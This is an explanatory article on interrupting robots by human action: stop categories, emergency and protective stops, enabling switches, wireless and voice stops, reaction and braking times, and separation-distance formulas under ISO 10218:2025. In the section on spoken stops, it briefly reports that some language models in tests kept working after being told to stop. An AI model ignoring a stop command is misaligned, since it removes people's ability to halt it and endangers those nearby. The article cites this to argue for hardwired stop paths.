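# Stopping a robot by human interaction: how people's touch, approach and commands interrupt autonomous motion or braking

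## What a stop is and what can trigger it

People need a way to interrupt robots that share their space. A person may press a button, walk up to the robot, touch it or take over its controls. The robot may then halt, give way or abandon an action it had started on its own. Factory robots have had such interruptions for decades, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) thoroughly revised its safety standard for those robots, ISO 10218, in 2025.

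A worker reaching across a bench for a part might hit their forearm against a robot arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second. The robot's sensors register the contact, the control software selects a reaction, and the arm brakes to a standstill. A person later restarts it. Each step before the standstill takes time, and the arm can keep pressing on the forearm until the reaction takes effect.

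### From contact to restart

Many arms designed for work near people measure the torque in each joint, and software uses those readings to estimate external torque, the part caused by outside contact rather than by the motors, the arm's weight or its motion. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) ran this check 1,000 times a second on a Franka arm, a lightweight robot common in research labs, so the wait for the next check is at most a millisecond. Their trigger was a contact force of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water. The force also takes time to build up to the trigger, and it builds more slowly against a soft forearm than against a steel plate.

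The time a robot takes to decide to stop varies widely with its software. When Škerlj and Haddadin timed the switch from one control program to another, the standard control package of ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, took about 210 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels more than 5 centimetres. Their own version never took more than 0.1 milliseconds. Some robots calculate a new braking motion instead of switching to a ready-made program. In an example from *Safe physical HRI* (2019), this took 8.5 milliseconds, with a worst case of 20.

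Braking is usually the longest part of a stop. For three of its arms, the manufacturer Universal Robots (2018) gave a realistic maximum emergency stopping time of about 300 milliseconds for the smallest and 400 for the two larger ones. It gave a worst case of 1,250 milliseconds if the monitoring of every joint fails at once while the robot is moving at top speed.

Where the sensor stands apart from the robot, the signal has further to go. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, broke down the delays for a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, that stops a humanoid robot by radio:

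| Link | Delay |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

With a working radio link, the worst-case delays add up to about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the time the robot itself takes to stop. If the link drops at the wrong moment, the system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the lost signal as a stop command, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

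Even a few milliseconds of sensing or computing, though short next to such figures, matter because the arm is still moving at full speed. In *ReflexArc* (2026), a humanoid with touch-sensitive skin swung its arm down onto a box. An extra 20 milliseconds of delay, about the time it takes to route the signal through a learned controller that runs 50 times a second, raised the impulse of the blow (its force added up over time) from 0.12 to 0.26 newton-seconds.

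Studies disagree about whether a fast reaction can reduce the peak force of an impact. Škerlj and Haddadin argue that no controller can affect the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, because the arm's inertia sets the peak force. When they drove their arm into a rigid surface 30 times, the peak was far above the 15-newton threshold that triggered the reaction, and the reaction only relieved the pressing that followed, in 0.12 seconds on average. The *ReflexArc* robot, however, did reduce the first peak. Sensing skin on the outside of an arm may detect contact sooner than torque sensors in the joints, so the limit probably depends on the sensor and on how stiff the contact is.

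Restarting normally takes a deliberate act. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the robot stays stopped until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency button, and then confirms on a control panel. On Škerlj and Haddadin's research arm, a push of more than 10 newtons starts the recovery.

### How far the arm travels

Delay and braking together determine how far a robot moves after the trigger:

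d = v·t_reaction + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed at the moment of the trigger, t_reaction is the time before braking begins, and a is the deceleration, which the formula treats as constant. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms to size the safety zone around an industrial arm. Its reaction time includes the scanner and controller delays and the time the brakes take to engage.

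*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a UR5, a mid-sized arm from Universal Robots: a speed of 0.3 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. The deceleration is 0.3/0.15, or 2 metres per second squared. The arm travels 2.4 centimetres before it starts to brake and 2.25 centimetres while braking, about 4.7 centimetres in total. At twice the speed, with the same reaction time and deceleration, it travels 13.8 centimetres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The formula includes only the robot's travel, but a person walking towards the arm also closes the gap.

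According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, whoever sets up one of the company's current arms can specify a maximum stopping time or distance, and the controller then keeps the arm slow enough to stop within that limit. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, considers speed monitoring normally necessary even on arms that limit their contact force, because a force-triggered stop takes time to act.

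### Motors, brakes and stop categories

A robot arm's motors can stop it by pushing against its motion, which gives a smooth, controlled deceleration. Each joint normally also has a holding brake, a mechanical brake that closes when it loses power and keeps the arm from sagging under its own weight. If the power fails while the arm is moving, the holding brakes also have to stop it because, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains, the joints would otherwise keep turning by inertia.

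IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What slows the arm | Power afterwards | What holds the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holding brakes | Off at once | Holding brakes |
| 1 | Motors | Off once the arm stands still | Holding brakes |
| 2 | Motors | Stays on | Motors |

In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the company's arms stay on the path.

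Because a category 2 stop leaves a powered machine next to a person, the safety system must check that the arm does not move while the motors hold it in place. This is called monitored standstill. On the robots that Rainbow Robotics' *stop category* describes, any change of position during monitored standstill triggers a category 0 stop. After a category 2 stop, the robot can resume work as soon as the danger has passed, whereas a stop that cuts the power requires a restart.

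*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with two emergency stops. One makes the arm motors hold their position, and helpers can then press a button on the arms to move them by hand. The other cuts the battery power, which shuts down the motors, sensors and control computer.

A stop's category number is only a limited guide to the force a person feels. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions with three robot arms, some of them covered in air-filled pads that trigger a stop on contact. They found that the stops built into real robots do not exactly match the textbook categories. On one arm, the UR10e, they wired the pads first to a category 2 stop and then to the emergency stop, which is category 1 on that robot. When the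 arm struck a fixed obstacle, the peak force was 10% lower with the category 2 stop than with no pads, and 56% lower with the emergency stop. The reaction times were similar, so the difference came from the way the robot stopped.

After the harder stop, the arm's joints were locked, so it could not bounce off the obstacle and kept pressing against it, though with less than the 140 newtons that the safety limits allow for a trapped hand. The maker of the pads advises against category 0 stops altogether because frequent ones could damage the robot.

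### Emergency, protective and normal stops

While the category describes how a robot stops, ISO 10218 also distinguishes stops by their purpose.

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to end a hazard, normally with a button that latches. The robot manufacturer ABB defines it in its manual as a stop that overrides every other control and stays in force until someone resets it by hand. Only stop categories 0 and 1 are permitted. Universal Robots tells customers not to rely on an emergency stop as a safeguard, because it works only if somebody acts.

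A safeguard such as a scanner, a light curtain or a contact monitor triggers a protective stop automatically. Manufacturers also use other names for it, such as "safeguard stop" and "safety stop". Universal Robots implements it as a category 2 stop and reserves category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits. ABB also makes a controlled stop the default for protective stops because it causes less wear.

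The normal stop is for ordinary occasions, such as the end of a shift, and should leave the robot in good order, for instance still holding its load. The 2025 revision made it a safety function, partly to discourage people from using the emergency button as an off switch, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

An enabling device is a hand control that a person must hold in its middle position for the robot to move. People typically use it while programming the robot from close by. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

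### What counts as a human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers many arrangements, but here it means that a person's act changes the robot's motion while it is under way. Approving a plan before the robot starts does not count, because the approval influences what the robot will do but cannot shorten a movement that has gone wrong. Watching a camera feed with no stop button within reach does not count either, because the watcher can only report what happened. A worker at the bench who touches the robot by accident does count, because the contact changes what the arm does next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, lists human takeover among the safety mechanisms, along with constraints, monitoring and recovery.

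The acts that can interrupt a robot fall into four kinds:

- a command, such as pressing a button or letting go of an enabling device
- an approach, which a scanner or a light curtain picks up
- a touch, whether deliberate or accidental
- a takeover, in which the person starts to steer the machine themselves.

The effects also vary. The robot may halt, or it may yield by going slack or moving away from the contact. The Franka arm in Škerlj and Haddadin's collision tests yielded, with its motors carrying only the arm's own weight. A person may also cancel braking that the machine began by itself, as when a driver overrides a car's automatic emergency brake. This keeps the machine moving, so misreading the person's intention has the opposite consequence from misreading it when the person wants the machine to stop.

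### How reliable a stop has to be

People near a robot depend on its stop working, so engineers treat the stop as a safety function, meaning a function of the control system whose failure raises the risk to people. They build it to a stated reliability, rated on one of two scales. Performance levels (PL) run from a to e, with e the most reliable, and safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 3 for machinery. Both are based largely on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that would keep the function from working when someone needed it. PL c allows fewer than three such failures per million hours, and PL d fewer than one.

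Universal Robots states that each safety function of its current arms has fewer than 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours, or one in more than 600 years of non-stop running, on average. The failure probabilities add up along the chain, as the delays do, so a protective stop triggered by a scanner is no more reliable than the scanner, even if the arm's own stop function is excellent.

Until 2025, ISO 10218 demanded PL d for practically every safety function of an industrial robot, together with a redundant design known as "category 3" (a category of circuit design, unrelated to the stop categories). The revision largely dropped this blanket rule. Its second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, which deals with complete robot installations, lists the safety functions one by one with a default level for each:

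| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) | PL d or SIL 2 |

Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

The emergency stop probably has the lowest requirement because the standards, as Ding and colleagues point out, treat it as a complement to other protection. The protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed the danger.

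The revision also divides robots into two classes, and very weak robots that pose no significant hazard now face lighter requirements, usually PL b. It absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the separate specification with force and pressure limits for contact between people and robots. It dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, only a whole application can be shown to be collaborative. Since 7 September 2026 both parts have been harmonised standards in the European Union, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that the robot meets the legal safety requirements they cover. They apply only to workplaces that exclude the public, and do not cover household robots, medical robots or service robots in public places.

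### Unintended and missed stops

A stop mechanism can fail in two ways: the robot doesn't stop when a person needs or asks it to (a missed stop), or it stops when there is no hazard and nobody wants it to (an unintended stop, or false stop).

Performance levels address missed stops caused by faults in the safety system, but not those caused by a poorly chosen threshold. A contact monitor set to 150 newtons may meet PL d and still let the arm keep pushing against a person who is pushing back with 100 newtons.

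Safeguards against faults can cause unintended stops. The air-filled pads tested by Svarny and colleagues are kept slightly above atmospheric pressure, so a puncture lowers the pressure and stops the robot. This prevents a damaged pad from failing to detect a collision, but it also means the robot can stop when nobody is near.

Bajrami and colleagues describe protective stops triggered by people who cross a robot's safety zone on their way somewhere else. The scanner has worked correctly, since it cannot detect whether a person is about to turn towards the arm, but production loses time while the robot stops, restarts and returns to full speed. With a smaller zone, fewer passers-by would trigger stops, but the robot would have to brake harder or move more slowly to stay safe.

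## Stops that a person commands

A person who presses a stop button makes their intention clear, whereas a scanner cannot detect what a passer-by intends. But with an emergency stop button, the robot runs until somebody presses it, so that person has to notice the danger and act in time. Other controls let the robot run only while somebody holds them. The simplest is the hold-to-run control, a button that moves the robot while it is held down. An enabling device also has to be held, but it only permits motion, and a separate control starts it.

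The difference matters most when something happens to the person or to the connection:

| Control | Person faints, lets go or drops it | Person clenches their hand | Connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired emergency stop button | Robot keeps moving | Robot keeps moving | Robot stops |
| Hold-to-run button with two positions | Robot stops | Robot keeps moving | Robot stops |
| Three-position enabling device | Robot stops | Robot stops | Robot stops |
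| Wireless emergency stop | Robot keeps moving | Robot keeps moving | Robot stops after a short wait |
| Spoken "stop" | Robot keeps moving | Robot keeps moving | Robot usually keeps moving |

### The emergency stop button

A wired emergency stop button normally sits in a circuit that constantly carries current. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart, which cuts the current and stops the robot. A cut cable has the same effect, so damaged wiring tends to stop the robot unintentionally rather than prevent the button from working. Once pressed, the button latches down until somebody twists or pulls it out, so the person who pressed it can let go and help an injured colleague.

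A single manual action should be enough to trigger an emergency stop, according to Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023). A stop that requires two taps in a menu would not meet this criterion.

Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015), in *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, point out that a worker may press the emergency stop button too late because they can't find it, or press it needlessly by bumping into it. A late press can be fatal, whereas a needless one only loses some production, so the design should favour stopping. International standards therefore require the button to be easy to hit and red on a yellow background, with no other button coloured red. However, Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2016), in *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device operated quickly*, treat pressing quickly and pressing surely as conflicting demands, and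 look for the position that best balances them.

### How quickly people press

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided a person's response into three parts: perceiving that the robot is moving dangerously, deciding to stop it, and moving a hand to the button. For the hand movement they used Fitts' law, a standard formula in the study of human movement:

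T = I·log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. Reaching a button 2.5 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres away therefore takes roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and each doubling of the distance adds about a tenth of a second.

Buttons on a teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming a robot, are much closer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had 12 men watch an industrial robot and hit the pendant's emergency button whenever the arm moved erratically. Each man made 60 stops, with buttons of two sizes in ten places. The hand took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds to reach the button. It was fastest when the button was on the front of the pendant, next to the other keys, because the hand had to change direction to reach the sides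 and top. The men reached the one-inch button about 7% faster than the half-inch one. The timer started only once the hand began to move, so these times exclude noticing the erratic movement and deciding to press the button.

In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues measured how quickly nine men stopped a robot arm when it moved too far. The arm moved back and forth between two points and went too far on three of every 20 to 30 movements. When it travelled at 15 centimetres per second, the men took about 0.4 seconds to stop it and it overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took 0.25 seconds, but it overran by 10.9 centimetres. A faster movement is easier to notice, but this only partly makes up for the extra speed.

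These men knew what to expect, whereas in an earlier Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a pendant button to raise the robot's arm and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, but a response two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds. In 1.42 seconds, the arm covers 20 centimetres at 14 centimetres per second, the top speed that Japan's industrial safety association recommended for programming. At 25 centimetres per second it covers more than 35 centimetres, while a person programming a robot may have their face only 20 to 30 centimetres from it. Helander and colleagues called the limit of 25 centimetres per second "clearly arbitrary", but it is still the maximum for reduced speed in ISO 10218-2:2025.

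In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot*, Beauchamp (1989) tested how five students and four industrial workers stopped a robot arm. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when it moved faster, when they were also doing a more demanding task, when the light was very dim, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 centimetres per second for a robot that has people working close to it and no "dead-man switch", a control that stops the robot when the person lets go.

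All of these experiments are small and more than 30 years old. Human reflexes have not changed since, but the volunteers were waiting for a fault, so their times are probably close to the best anyone could manage at work. Even an alert person, reacting in 0.3 seconds, takes nearly four times as long as the UR5 arm in the earlier example, which reacts automatically in 0.08 seconds.

### Why people fail to press

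People sometimes press too late, and sometimes they don't press at all. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* measured how often nine men aged 20 to 30 failed to press, and how far the arm travelled when they did respond. Volunteers in a laboratory only have to watch for the signal and lose nothing by pressing, so the count probably understates how often people fail to press in a factory.

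Helander and colleagues explain missed presses with signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a real signal from harmless variation. A worker sees a movement that might be dangerous and presses once it looks suspicious enough. That threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake for the worker. If restarting the robot is laborious, or a supervisor wants to "keep the line moving", workers will wait for stronger evidence, and some dangerous movements will pass as normal. Managers can lower the threshold by making it clear that nobody gets into trouble for a needless stop. Better lighting and a more visible arm also help by making dangerous movements easier to tell from harmless ones.

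Accident records suggest that some workers killed by robots had never stopped the machine. Hoshi and Sugimoto report that 18 of the 23 people killed by industrial robots in Japan between 2000 and 2009 died while troubleshooting a live machine. In a typical fault, a part sits slightly out of place and catches the robot's hand. The robot stops, a worker goes in to straighten the part, and the robot starts moving again. These workers may have seen no reason to command a stop because the robot was already still.

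Dźwiarek, of Poland's Central Institute for Labour Protection, analysed about 700 machine accidents and concluded that designers should treat a worker's incorrect behaviour as a normal event. For stop controls, that means not relying on the worker to act correctly at the right moment.

### Why the enabling device has three positions

A control that stops the robot when released saves the time it takes to reach a button, and it also works if the person faints. But a two-position switch keeps the robot running as long as the person holds it, and Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* cites studies and anecdotes in which many people tightened their grip when in danger.

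An enabling device has a second "off" position beyond its "on" position. The robot manufacturer Epson labels this third position "panic" in its manual, *Enable Switch*.

A startled person who clenches an enabling switch will relax their hand a moment later, and the switch then passes through its middle position again. If the contacts closed there, the robot would start moving while the person was still recovering. Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues explain in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery* that the contacts must therefore stay open until the person has let go completely.

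A person may hold the switch for hours while programming, so the force it requires also matters. Fukui and colleagues, who work for the switch manufacturer IDEC, helped establish an international standard, IEC 60947-5-8, in 2006. Holding the middle position must take no more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and pushing through to the third position must take at least twice the force of the middle one. If the difference were smaller, people would have to keep their grip very even, and anyone tired or distracted would keep stopping the robot by accident.

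However, the device does not stop the robot if a person freezes with their grip unchanged, because the switch stays in the middle position.

### What startled hands do

The 1999 US robot safety standard justified the enabling switch's third position with a short note that, in tests, people in an emergency either let go or clenched. The note does not give the share of each. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* calls a startled person's reaction unpredictable. IDEC sells these switches, but experiments on grip lend the idea some support.

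Novembre, Pawar and colleagues (2018), in *Saliency Detection as a Reactive Process*, asked people to pinch a force sensor steadily between thumb and forefinger with their eyes closed. At unexpected moments they heard a tone or felt a small electric pulse at the wrist. Their grip loosened, most strongly after about 0.1 seconds, then tightened, peaking at about 0.25 seconds. A slower increase followed and lasted until about two seconds after the stimulus. So the same surprise can produce both reactions in turn. But the initial loosening was only about 0.007 newtons, far too little to move a switch, and the researchers had deliberately kept the stimuli too mild to startle anyone.

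Stronger stimuli seem to favour clenching, at least when a person is already about to grip. In *StartReact effects in first dorsal interosseous muscle are absent in a pinch*, people pinched a pen and bent their elbow at a signal. When the signal startled them, their hand and arm muscles responded sooner and more strongly. Neither experiment involved a robot moving towards someone who held a pendant, so the proportion of people who would clench remains uncertain, though it matters less with a three-position switch.

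Another approach is to avoid startling people. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) recorded how often 29 people made involuntary movements near a moving robot. It used the results to limit the robot's speed so that the probability of such a movement stays below a chosen value. In a first trial with 11 people, the limit prevented involuntary movements.

### Two hands, several people and hand guiding

Large pendants often have an enabling switch for each hand, so that people can change hands without stopping the robot. The second switch adds a way to fail, because one hand might clench while the other still holds its switch in the middle position. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 therefore gave a hard squeeze on either switch priority over whatever the other hand was doing. It also ruled out designs in which dropping the device could cause a fault that allows motion.

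If several people are inside the robot's fence, each of them needs a device, and the robot moves only while all of them hold theirs in the middle position, so one frightened person can stop it for everyone. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Ask the Experts*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots warns that the device may be connected to only some of the hazards, for instance the arm but not a turntable next to it, whereas the safety standard requires it to stop everything that could injure the person holding it.

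The 2025 revision requires a three-position device on the pendant of any robot above the lightest class, according to *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* by Shida (2026), who works for IDEC. Robots in the lightest class have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. They can omit the device if a risk assessment supports it.

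In hand guiding, a person holds the arm or a handle on it and leads it through part of a job. The person is touching the robot the whole time, with no gap that would give them time to react, so a stop on release is particularly useful. A three-position switch in the handle lets the person stop the arm with the same hand that steers it, by letting go or clenching. Some arms accept a push as a command even without a handle, but they must then distinguish it from an accidental bump.

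### Wireless stops

A stop button mounted on a mobile robot is awkward to use. Fujitani, Oonishi and colleagues point out in *Proposal of a next-generation emergency stop system that "Assist" human for well-being* that a person has to walk up to the moving robot to press the button. A radio transmitter lets people stop the robot from a distance, but the radio link can drop out.

A wireless stop button is safer if its transmitter sends a message many times a second to confirm that the link works and nobody has pressed stop. If it sent a message only when somebody pressed the button, a lost link would go unnoticed until somebody needed it. The robot may move only while the messages arrive, so it stops if somebody presses the button, the battery goes flat, interference blocks the signal or the person walks out of range. The radio link therefore works like a hold-to-run control, although the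 person still presses the button to stop the robot.

The designer has to choose how long the robot waits for a missing message before it stops. If the wait is too short, every burst of interference stops the robot, but a longer wait keeps it moving after a real failure, for up to 192 milliseconds in the humanoid cell of Ding and colleagues. The link also can't detect what has happened to the person. If they faint while their transmitter is working, the robot keeps running unless they were holding an enabling switch on the transmitter.

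### When people stop an approaching humanoid

People also stop robots that pose no immediate danger but come uncomfortably close. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured when this happens. A humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight towards 41 seated people, most of them from a university community, from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. Each person clicked a mouse when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, with its hands 0, 25, 35 or 45 centimetres in front of its torso. Each person was tested with all four positions in both a narrow room and a wide one.

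| How far the hands reached forward | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance that covers 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

The last column gives the minimum distance a robot would have had to keep to stay outside the stopping distance of four in five people. This distance is well above the averages because stopping distances varied widely from person to person.

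People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were outstretched than when they were down. The researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and the outstretched hands reached 45 centimetres further forward. People therefore left 9 to 14 centimetres less free space in front of the hands than they left in front of the torso when the arms were down, so they allowed for only part of the arms' reach. The experiment can't show whether they were judging by the hands, the torso or the robot's whole posture.

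Room width had no detectable effect on the stopping distance, although 36 of the 41 people said they felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room. People can evidently feel uneasy for a while without pressing anything, so a robot that treats the lack of a stop command as approval will sometimes be wrong.

The distances give the robot's final position, which it reached after people had decided to stop it, clicked, and waited for the software to respond and the robot to brake. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot travels 12 centimetres during 0.3 seconds of human reaction alone. Participants could respond only by clicking, though they might otherwise have leaned away or spoken to the robot.

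Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the figures to plan its approach. In their calculation, a robot that has to come within 1.10 metres of a person stops at 1.47 metres with its arms outstretched, lowers them, and then continues. They did not test how people react to a robot that moves its arms in front of them.

### Spoken and gestured stops

The mouse click in that experiment triggered the robot's standard stopping command, and the researchers kept a separate hardware emergency stop at hand. A spoken "stop" needs the same backup because it passes through many more steps than a button press. A microphone has to pick up the word over the room's noise, and software has to turn it into text. On robots that run on language models, the model then interprets the text and chooses an action. A humanoid walking towards the speaker at 0.4 metres per second keeps approaching during these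 steps.

Language models are useful for ordinary commands because they can interpret what a person means. A model can follow "stop when you get to the table" and ignore a person who is telling a colleague to stop. But because it interprets commands, it can also misread a plain "stop" or weigh it against its current task. In tests, some language models have continued a task after being told to stop.

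A wired emergency stop carries a current during normal operation, so a broken wire stops the robot. A voice channel is normally quiet, so a dead microphone can be mistaken for a room where nobody has spoken. Designers can add a self-test for the microphone, but it won't detect speech recognition errors caused by an accent. Raising a palm in front of a camera has similar weaknesses as a stop command, and the camera also has to be pointing at the person.

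Engineers also can't easily give such a channel a reliability rating. They can use the known failure rates of a switch and a relay to calculate the probability of a dangerous failure. But a language model's errors depend on the wording, the background noise and the rest of the conversation, and an update can change them. According to Shida, safety functions on pendants, such as the emergency stop and the enabling switch, have to be hardwired and can't be controls on a screen.

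The case for a separate path applies to any learned controller, whether or not it processes speech. People often want to stop a robot because its controller is doing something wrong. If the stop signal has to go through that controller, the same fault may block it. A separate path acts directly on the safety system, which brakes the motors whatever the controller is commanding. The controller can still receive a copy of the signal, so that it doesn't treat the halt as an obstacle and push harder when the power returns.

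A separate stop path is cruder because it can't delay the stop until a convenient moment or have the robot put down a cup of coffee first. On a legged robot, it also needs a simple fallback controller, a program that brings the robot to a stable resting state, because cutting the power could make the robot fall. Spoken and gestured stops are still worth adding. They help people whose hands are full and visitors who don't know where the stop button is, and a false alarm from a background radio usually causes only a short pause.

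### Reset and restart

After an emergency stop, somebody has to release the latched button by hand. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires them to do this at the button that triggered the stop, which brings them to the place where somebody saw a problem. Releasing the button must not set the robot moving. It only allows a restart, which takes a second, deliberate action.

Releasing the button and restarting the robot are separate steps. Releasing the button means that the reason for the stop has gone, but people may still be near the robot, and the person at the button may not be able to tell. Hoshi and Sugimoto describe production lines where nobody at the operating panel can see a worker inside the danger zone. The person who restarts the robot should therefore stand outside the zone with a clear view of all of it, and should have the authority to refuse if pressed to resume production.

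Starting a machine too early can kill someone, while starting it late only wastes time, so the risks are the reverse of those for stopping. Hoshi and Sugimoto therefore let a machine start only if its safety conditions are met and a person presses the start button. The machine first confirms the conditions and lights a lamp, and the button works only after that. Under the standards, the button is preferably white and is recessed or covered so that nobody starts the machine by brushing against it.

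When several people work inside a machine, a procedure called lockout prevents it from starting until the last person has left. Each worker puts a lock on the start switch before going in and removes it after coming out. If someone loses a key, the machine stays off, which is safe, but workers are in danger if someone goes in without fitting a lock or a colleague in a hurry opens one with a spare key. Hoshi and Sugimoto report that lockout had not become common in Japan, probably because a single worker who is slow to come out delays the whole line.

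## Stops triggered by a person coming close

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before anyone can reach it. Unlike a stop button, this doesn't depend on anybody noticing the danger. Shida lists it, alongside force limits and hand guiding, as one of three ways to protect people who share a space with any robot above the lightest class. The sensing usually comes from external observer systems, as Marvel and Norcross call them in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, so the installer has to work out how much distance the robot needs.

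### The protective distance

The protective distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. ISO/TS 15066 introduced the formula, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made "separation distance" a defined term, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, it is:

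S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + v_r·t_s/2 + C

The first term is the distance the person covers at speed v_h while the robot reacts (t_r) and brakes (t_s). The next two are the distances the robot travels before and during braking, as in the earlier formula, where v_r is its speed. C allows for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.

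If the system can't measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Within half a metre of the robot, this rises to 2.0 metres per second (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). The reach allowance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, it is eight times the amount by which the size of the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 millimetres, so a curtain that detects objects from 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres.

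Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, with allowances of 0.3 metres. Braking takes 0.4 seconds from 1.0 metre per second and 0.2 seconds from 0.5 metres per second.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
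| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective distance | 1.40 m | 0.88 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance, so slow braking matters mainly because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. In the humanoid cell described earlier, a stop could take 1.1 seconds, and a person would walk nearly 1.8 metres in that time.

The protective distance also has to be recalculated when conditions change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, its braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared, and its position measurement becomes 10 centimetres less certain. The protective distance grows by 0.96 metres to 2.86 metres, so a robot 2 metres away, which was just far enough before, is now 0.86 metres too close. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase.

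### Slowing down before stopping

With a person 1.2 metres away, the robot in the example has to stop if it is moving at full speed, but at half speed it has 32 centimetres to spare. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the fastest it may move at a gap d, where a is its deceleration:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·t_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a·t_r − v_h

With the example's values, the robot may move at 0.62 metres per second when the gap is 1 metre and at 0.3 metres per second when the gap is 70 centimetres. At 46 centimetres, it has to stand still.

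The robot has to start slowing when the person is about 1.6 metres away to be at half speed by 0.88 metres, because the two can close another 73 centimetres while it reacts and brakes. If the person keeps walking straight at it, the robot will still have to stop. But many people stop at a workbench or turn away first, and then the robot only loses some speed and avoids a full stop and restart.

In the two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows proportionally as someone crosses the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one. The researchers found this simple rule sufficient, and a safety assessor can easily follow it.

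### Fixed zones and live distances

A fixed zone must be large enough for the worst case, in which the person walks straight towards the robot. A system that continuously measures people's movements can update the required distance. In the example, the robot at full speed needs 1.40 metres if the person is walking towards it, but only 0.60 metres if the person is standing still.

A person may start moving just after the system measures their position, so a live system needs an upper bound on how far they could move before the robot has stopped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes controllers that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach in that time. According to the paper, robots with these controllers can keep working about 20 centimetres from a person, provided the system can measure the person's pose without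 interruption.

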